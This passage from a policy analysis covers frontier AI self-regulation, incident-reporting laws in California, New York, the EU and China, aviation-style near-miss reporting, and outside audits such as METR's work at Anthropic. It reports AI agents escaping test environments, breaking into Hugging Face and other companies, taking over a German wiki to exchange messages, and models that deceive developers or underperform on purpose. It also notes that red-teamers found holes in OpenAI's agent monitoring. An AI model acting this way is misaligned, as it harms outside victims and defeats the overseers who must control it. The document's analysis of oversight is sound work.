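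The evidence for the institute's success is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care, because the institute inspected every operator, leaving no non-members for comparison. The government also changed its own rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of those changes from the institute's.

### Which conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | American nuclear power | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
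| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders check performance | No | Yes, against common standards | Beginning, but each company writes its own standards |
| Poor performers face a penalty | In theory, expulsion | Low grades, higher insurance rates, a possible shutdown | Modest fines in California and a risk of lawsuits |
| Companies suffer from each other's failures | Through reputation | Through reputation and shared liability | Through reputation |
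| Competition is limited | No | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can measure results | Yes, for pollution | Partly | Hardly at all for misuse |

AI looks more like the chemical industry on most of these points. One advantage over chemicals is that only a few companies train the most capable models, and six signatories can watch each other more easily than 160 can. But a group of six leaves out the Chinese developers and most producers of open-weight models, whereas the nuclear institute covered every plant in the country.

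The missing penalty is probably the most important difference. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", and say these could be certifiers, journalists or campaign groups as well as a state regulator. AI has such outsiders, including FAR.AI and the Midas Project, but they are poorly informed about misuse because the logs belong to the companies. King and Lenox could do their study only because a law had forced factories to report emissions, and nobody could do the same study of AI misuse today.

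A shared liability scheme might be the easiest part of the nuclear model to copy. If every frontier developer had to help pay compensation after a catastrophe caused with any one developer's model, each would have a financial reason to inspect the others. The scheme would work poorly for small harms such as fraud, where it is often hard to show which model a criminal used.

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar institute for offshore oil. Its co-chairman Bill Reilly said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

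### Whether voluntary frameworks delay law

Critics fear that voluntary frameworks give politicians an excuse not to legislate. Trump, for example, could cite the September accord as proof that no federal law is needed. The chemical industry's association, which designed Responsible Care, also began with the aim of protecting its members from regulation they considered harmful.

Other evidence suggests that voluntary commitments don't prevent binding rules. The Biden administration obtained its pledge in July 2023 and that October issued an executive order requiring companies to report on their largest training runs. California and New York passed their laws after the companies had published frameworks. The accord leaves room for legislation, which OpenAI and Amodei have requested. Bills on frontier AI had already been stalling in Congress for months before the accord. Just Security blamed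 partisanship, disputes over whether federal law should override state law, and fear of losing to China.

The nuclear case suggests that a voluntary body and a regulator can coexist for a long time. In 1991 Congress's auditors examined whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was relying on evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations instead of doing its own oversight, and noted that the industry had not created the institute to replace the regulator. The two bodies still prepare the country's report under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety together, most recently in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). But the NRC was already four years old when the institute began. In AI, the voluntary frameworks came first, and the United States has no comparable agency for them to supplement.

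The claim that the pledges delayed a federal law remains unproven, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without them. Their influence on the content of laws is easier to see in California, where SB 53 largely wrote existing company practice into law. Companies are also helping to draft the next laws. In October 2026, a leaked AI safety bill from Anthropic caused a backlash, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that the company's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue.

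## Laws that require companies to report incidents

A reporting duty legally obliges a company to tell an authority about certain events, so the company no longer decides whether to disclose them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives two examples of how companies have handled that decision. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government a month later by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

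### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting law has to specify who must report, which events count, how soon the report is due, who receives it, who else may read it, and what happens to a company that fails to report. A gap in one part can make the others ineffective. For example, a strict deadline would have done little for Australia if an email to a general inbox counted as a report.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice | China: generative AI measures |
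| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 15 August 2023 |
| Who must report | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China |
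| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Almost the same definition | A "serious incident" | Illegal content, or a user's illegal activity |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same circumstances | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No fixed number of days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; police or similar within 24 hours | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The "relevant competent departments" |
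| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

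For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a penalty of 3% would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
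- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that can qualify without causing harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is killed or injured, the developer does not have to report the theft. The definition in the act's chapter on whistleblowers is wider and also covers thefts that lead only to property damage.

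A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have either given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted "with no meaningful human oversight" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime like murder or theft.

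New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final, amended version in March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the amendments aligned key definitions with California's but kept a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. They also let the new state office write further rules, including on what a developer must report after an incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which has the same deadline and takes effect at the start of 2027.

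The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter as much as the deadline's length. California counts 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose a developer has enough information for a reasonable belief on 4 March and finishes its investigation on 22 March. Its New York report is due on 7 March. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only on 22 March, which would make the report due on 6 April. Such a delay is a realistic concern, since OpenAI admitted to Australia that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation.

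The 24-hour rule in both states, which lets a developer go straight to the police, applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk. A user's threat of violence is not a critical safety incident, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

Neither duty covers models trained with less computing power, although California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving such models. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, the law will not cover those models until the legislature changes the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the threshold.

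### The European Union

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims.

The Act does not put a number of days on "without undue delay". The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, does:

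| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. That is probably why developers have longer to report a death than a hack. It can take a while to establish whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death, while a breach may still be spreading.

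The EU's exact reporting deadlines come from the code, which is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act, though it can argue about what counts as undue delay.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out two other useful features of the code. Signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it easier to report a doubtful case. The code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Signatories don't have to report them, but must take them into account when identifying risks, and must reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.

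### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have by far the lowest threshold for reporting, since a single attempted fraud could be enough. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a provider discovers that a user is using the service for illegal activity, it must warn the user, restrict the service or close the account, and it must also keep records and report the activity.

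Of the four regimes, only this one treats misuse itself as a reason to report. The drawback of its low threshold is that it can also cover political speech. The measures prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or harms the country's image, so a provider may have to report a dissident under the same article as a fraudster.

The measures exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Where other laws set penalties, the measures apply those penalties. These laws include the Cybersecurity Law, and an amended version with higher fines took effect in January 2026.

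### The federal gap in the United States

No US federal law generally requires a developer to report dangerous model behaviour or misuse, but Merken and Scarcella explain that some federal laws sometimes apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Some federal laws also require healthcare and financial companies to report exposed personal data, and all 50 states have laws on data breaches.

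Incident-reporting laws protect investors and the people whose data a company loses. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital may have to notify its patients. But the developer's own systems are intact, its investors may not be concerned, and it has no general federal duty to tell anyone about the attack.

A bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would fill much of the gap for behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents in July. The bill appears to concern models' own behaviour, so it might not cover a model that follows a fraudster's instructions. If Congress passes a reporting law at least roughly as strict as those in California and New York, each state could accept compliance with it in place of its own requirements.

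### Four cases

The table applies each regime to four cases. In the hacking case, no one dies and the hackers steal data from about 30 companies, much as the group that used Claude Code in 2025 tried to do. "No" means the law lets the company decide whether to report.

| Regime | State-backed hackers use a hosted model | A user plans violence, and nobody is hurt yet | A model leaves its test environment and injures nobody | Testers find a near miss |
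| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | No | No | No, unless it deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |
| New York, from 2027 | No | No | No, with the same exception | No |
| EU | Probably, if the developer signed the code; otherwise only if the harm is serious enough | No | Disputed | No, but signatories must learn from it |
| China | Yes, if the service is open to the public there | Yes, if the plan is illegal and the service is open to the public there | No | No |
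| US federal law | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |

California's law might not apply to an attack by state-backed hackers, even one that did $2 billion in damage, because a lawyer could argue that the attack had meaningful human oversight. In the 2025 campaign, humans approved the main decisions. China's rule would not have helped either, because Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, and a duty to inform the Chinese government does not protect victims from hackers who work for it.

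When a user is planning violence, the AI Act's reporting duty applies only after serious harm, which is too late for a warning. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act might fill the gap, because it requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. But it is not settled whether a developer that stores private chatbot conversations counts as a hosting service. In Canada, where the Tumbler Ridge shooting took place, no binding AI law applied.

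According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Californian officials concluded that an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment and break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

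European lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but that future incidents may escape the duty. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably didn't, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches the internet by accident fits neither category well, because its developer meant to run a laboratory test but the agent broke into real servers. Fischer and Presta add that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding.

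None of the regimes requires companies to report a near miss on its own. However, a Californian developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The summary might mention a near miss, but only if the developer considers it relevant to a catastrophe.

### How much misuse falls below the thresholds

Almost all ordinary misuse falls below the American thresholds. A fraud ring that took $5,000 from each victim would need more than 200,000 victims to do over $1 billion in damage. Even then, SB 53 would apply only if a single incident caused all the losses and the model had run the fraud without meaningful human oversight, which most fraudsters presumably provide.

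When a person causes harm with a model's help, California's law requires the developer to report it only if the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction. If a gunman planned an attack with a chatbot's help and killed 60 people, the developer would have nothing to report, even though the deaths would exceed the law's threshold, because the model neither helped with such a weapon nor acted on its own.

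None of the cases described earlier from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which the company published voluntarily, seems to have met California's definition. Anthropic caught the chikungunya project at the grant-application stage. The dating-app studio deceived at least 25,000 people, but their losses would have had to average more than $40,000 each to pass $1 billion. The ShinyHunters affiliates' thefts were serious, but there is no sign of deaths or of damage on that scale.

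EU law would cover somewhat more incidents. A scam that ruined many people could count as serious harm to property, and a suicide that a chatbot contributed to could count as a death. But the developer has to learn about the harm, which usually happens outside its systems, and connect it to the model. A small fraud or a network of fake news sites would often fall below the EU threshold too.

SB 53's definition of an incident is narrow partly by design. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about severe risks, so that legislators don't act too early, on guesses, or too late. The law was not meant to record online crime. But the same report concludes that California will need to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and the present definition makes that difficult.

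### What companies have filed so far

OpenAI has made the best-known filing under any of these laws. It told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Its record on two other incidents from May 2026 is less clear:

| Incident | Report to the AI Office |
| --- | --- |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Filed |
| Agents take over a dormant German wiki and use it to exchange messages | Accounts conflict |
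| Agents use RubyGems, a public registry of software | None by mid-September |

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters as saying that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed a report about the wiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), published later that month, states that OpenAI did not report the incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports Regnier as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but it is unclear which incident he meant, which may explain the conflict. A public register listing only the date and subject of each report would have shown whether OpenAI had reported the wiki incident.

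Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems case, saying that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv takes the missing report as a sign that OpenAI may interpret the duty to report narrowly. Hennis, by contrast, believes that OpenAI did report the wiki and that the law probably didn't require it to. Both interpretations are possible because the definition is so vague.

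The Commission has begun to use its new powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). In September, Regnier warned that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Euronews article, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and, most relevant to misuse,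 how the companies monitor the use of their models.

Much less is known about California. The state keeps reports confidential and will publish anonymised totals only from January 2027, so outsiders can't tell whether it has received any. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that none of the known cases of agents breaking out had clearly met the definition in the state laws, and they mention no fines. The most prominent accusation under SB 53 concerns a different duty. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of a model. Only the state's attorney general can sue over such a violation.

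OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In September, the company made a similar request to Congress.

### What aviation learned about near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

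The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. But pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others now send accounts of mistakes and hazards to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. At least two analysts read each report, and NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds an account to a public database. NASA also alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

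A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation, but it can't use the report as evidence against the pilot unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

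An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a pilot has made a mistake that carries a 60-day suspension, and there is a 5% chance that the FAA will find out on its own. If the pilot stays silent, the expected suspension is 0.05 × 60 = 3 days. Reporting without immunity would bring the full 60 days, so the pilot stays silent. Immunity reduces that to zero, which makes reporting the better choice. The system received around 100,000 reports a year before the pandemic.

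GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends something similar for AI. It proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, testing and internal use. It also proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which spare companies some penalties if they report early and candidly.

### Where the comparison with aviation fails

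Immunity from a regulator is worth much less to an AI company than to a pilot, because companies usually fear lawsuits more than regulatory penalties. Suppose a developer finds an incident that could lead to a $1 million fine and $100 million in damages paid to victims, and there is again a 5% chance that outsiders will discover it on their own.

| The developer's choice | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
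| Stays silent | 0.05 × $101 million = $5.05 million |
| Reports; the regulator waives the fine, but victims learn of the incident and sue | $100 million |
| Reports; the regulator waives the fine and keeps the report secret | 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million |

Even with immunity and perfect secrecy, the developer gains only $50,000 by reporting, which may not cover its legal costs. A large penalty for silence would change the developer's incentive to report much more than a waiver would. If an undisclosed incident could bring a fine of $600 million, silence would cost $35 million on average, while the confidential report would still cost $5 million. Secrecy also keeps the developer's costs down by preventing the people it harmed from finding out, which clearly hurts them.

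Anonymity is also harder to achieve. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, but so few companies train frontier models that anyone in the industry could probably guess which one had written a detailed report.

Pilots also know when they have made a mistake, whereas in misuse an adversary conceals the event from the company that is supposed to report it. Airlines must report accidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates them independently, so aviation does not rely on confidential reports for the worst events.

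A closer parallel might be the individual engineer or investigator at an AI company who sees something go wrong. SB 53 protects some employees who go to the authorities, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee reporting an ordinary near miss would not meet that standard. A neutral body that collected such accounts and removed the names would not need a precise legal definition of a near miss, because it could accept whatever people thought worth reporting, as in aviation.

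### Objections to a reporting duty

A broad duty to report could produce more reports than the authorities can handle. If every blocked request for malicious code counted as a near miss, one developer could have to report thousands a day. NASA handles a large volume of reports by sorting them and fully analysing only some, and an AI regulator could do the same. A law could also require only totals for routine events, and separate reports when somebody got past a safeguard in a way that could have caused serious harm. American state laws currently require too few reports, and did not require one even for the break-in at Hugging Face.

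The danger is greater when reports concern private conversations. Caio Machado, whom CIVICUS interviewed, wants the law to provide a direct route for reporting imminent threats and to tell users when a company may share what they write. In British Columbia, the government is suing OpenAI for not warning the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, while the independent privacy commissioner is examining how the company handled personal information. It makes sense to write separate laws, with separate thresholds, for reporting serious hacking and for reporting people who might become violent, because the first needs few private conversations and the second depends on them.

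Leaks are another risk, because a report on a jailbreak that still works could teach criminals how to use it. California limits this risk by requiring only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Such a report would tell criminals little, but it wouldn't help other developers much either. They would learn more if the state shared the technical details once the developer had fixed the flaw, which is normal practice in computer security.

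Companies also fear that their reports will be used as evidence in court, and neither California's nor New York's reporting section prevents this. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure bars courts from admitting reports made under it as evidence, but victims can still sue and prove the facts from other records. That seems a fair compromise for AI, because reporting leaves the company no worse off and victims lose nothing they would have had without the report. Companies face little criminal risk when a model acted on its own because, as Fischer and Presta note, the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access.

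The burden on small firms is easier to address. California and New York require smaller developers of frontier models to report incidents too, but fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to do so. Filling in the form takes little time. Investigating an incident can take weeks, but a responsible company would have to do that anyway. The drawback of exempting small companies from fines is that their models can be misused just as badly as a large company's. A company that operates in several places also has to keep track of different definitions and deadlines, which a single federal law could simplify.

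### What a duty to report cannot fix

A reporting law can reveal only the incidents that companies detect. Suppose developers detect 60% of the serious misuse of their models and voluntarily report half of what they detect, so the authorities hear about 30% of it. If every developer obeyed a reporting law, this would rise to 60%. But economic models of disclosure suggest that the law could also make companies look less hard for misuse, which would shrink the gain. If detection fell below 30%, the authorities would hear about less misuse than they did without the law.

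Deadlines have the same limit because they start with discovery or reasonable suspicion. A 72-hour deadline would not have helped when a Claude model broke into another organisation's system in January 2026, because Anthropic discovered the break-in about seven months later. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. Reporting laws already existed in several places, but none of them revealed these incidents.

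Legislators can make companies search harder for incidents by regulating detection as well as reporting. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident later, and making it easier to trace an agent's actions to the company responsible. The EU's code suggests monitoring public forums and software repositories for signs of how people use a model. Hennis points out that this method might have revealed the agents on the German wiki. But storing conversations threatens privacy, and record-keeping rules help only where developers have records. The developer of an open-weight model can have very few, and therefore almost nothing to report, even under the strictest reporting law.

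## Oversight by auditors, evaluators and governments

An outsider with enough access to a company could check how much misuse it finds, whom it tells, and whether its models behave as it claims. What auditors should ask to see is now a practical question, because the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

### What an outsider would need to see

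An auditor checking what a misuse classifier missed would do better to sample conversations that scored just below its alarm threshold than to sample all logs at random, because misuse is so rare that a random sample would be nearly useless. Suppose the classifier missed 100 malicious conversations among 100 million. A random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. If 60 of the 100 were among the 100,000 highest-scoring conversations that raised no alarm, a sample of 10,000 from that group would include about six.

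Seeded test cases give a more direct measure. The auditor opens accounts, uses them as a fraudster or extortionist would, and counts how many the company catches. If the company catches 120 of 200 accounts, its detection rate for that kind of behaviour is 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. A company can plant its own cases, but its detection team is less likely to guess what an outsider will try. Someone senior at the company has to know about the test, or the company might report the auditor to the police.

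A method ecologists use to count fish could help auditors estimate how much misuse has gone undetected. Suppose a company has banned 600 malicious accounts. An auditor searches the company's logs by a different method and finds 200, 120 of which the company had already banned. The company had caught 60% of the auditor's accounts. If it catches the same share of all malicious accounts, there are about 1,000 in total. This assumes the two methods are independent. If both mostly catch careless users, the lists overlap too much and the auditor underestimates the total. None of these methods reveals misuse of open-weight models on private hardware.

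Checking disclosure requires different evidence. The auditor needs internal incident records that show when the first alert came, who reviewed it, what they recommended, who decided and whom the company told. A list that the company draws up for the auditor is not enough, because it may leave out the most embarrassing cases. Financial auditors looking for missing entries start from raw documents, such as delivery notes, and check that each one was entered in the ledger. An AI auditor could pick 200 accounts that the company banned for violent content and look for a recorded decision on whether to call the police in each case. If someone had done this at OpenAI in the second half of 2025, the sample might have included the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, and the auditor might have seen what the investigators recommended.

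To check that a model behaves predictably, an auditor needs the version customers use, a version with the safeguards off, and the chance to repeat the tests after every update. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly thinks repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Small changes take many tests to detect. If an update raises the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests from 1% to 2%, the auditor needs about 2,300 tests of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

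The auditor also needs some assurance that the model isn't hiding its abilities. When the non-profit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. That confidence depends partly on OpenAI having answered truthfully.

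### Four kinds of overseer

| Overseer | Access | Who pays | What it can do about a bad finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor that the company hires | What the contract allows | The company | Refuse to approve the controls, or resign |
| Independent evaluator, such as METR | What the company agrees to | Mostly donors | Publish, unless the company has a right to redact |
| Government testing body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | What the company agrees to | Taxpayers | Publish, or warn ministers |
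| Licensing regulator | What the law lets it demand | Taxpayers, or fees from the industry | Refuse or withdraw permission to sell the model |

Only the regulator can stop a release on its own authority. The others have to persuade the company, or someone with power over it.

Anthropic has gone furthest in opening up to independent evaluators. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes, six METR employees got desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, but the company can still require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, including having no equity in the company.

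When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The comparison fairly describes where the evaluators work, but it greatly overstates their power.

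### What METR found at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's largest published study from inside a developer, a small team examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. The study did not deal with misuse, but it shows what an evaluator can achieve with good access and no legal powers.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units by which developers charge for model use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that Anthropic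 could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The main public evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers,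 so it may not carry over to messier work.

Readers can't check a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to say which kinds of evidence Anthropic had redacted and whether they mattered, and it wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

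METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two in the private version and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for readers.

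Anthropic's public wording was literally defensible, but it understated the acceleration on a point that mattered. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

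METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and judged the evidence inadequate to conclude that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere.

An auditor with both the public and private versions of a misuse report could compare them. If a company published 20 cases and had 200 in its private files, the auditor could say, without naming any users, whether the 20 gave a fair impression of the 200.

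Evaluators have also tested detection systems from inside AI companies, though these systems monitor the companies' own AI agents, not their customers. METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did a three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in its monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Unless auditors can return to repeat a test, they have to rely on the company's claim that it fixed the problem.

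### Who may talk to an evaluator

Evaluators can't tell from records alone which files matter, so they depend heavily on employees who will tell them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised the question of what employees can safely say. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissal.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the three had done.

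Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

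Nobody outside OpenAI can decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared. Both may be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing a job that involves talking to outsiders. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and security details, even from an evaluator it invited.

The effect on other employees could be large whichever account is right. Suppose five people know about a problem, and each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The probability that the evaluator hears about it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 10%, that probability falls to about 41%, and the evaluator would have no way of noticing the drop.

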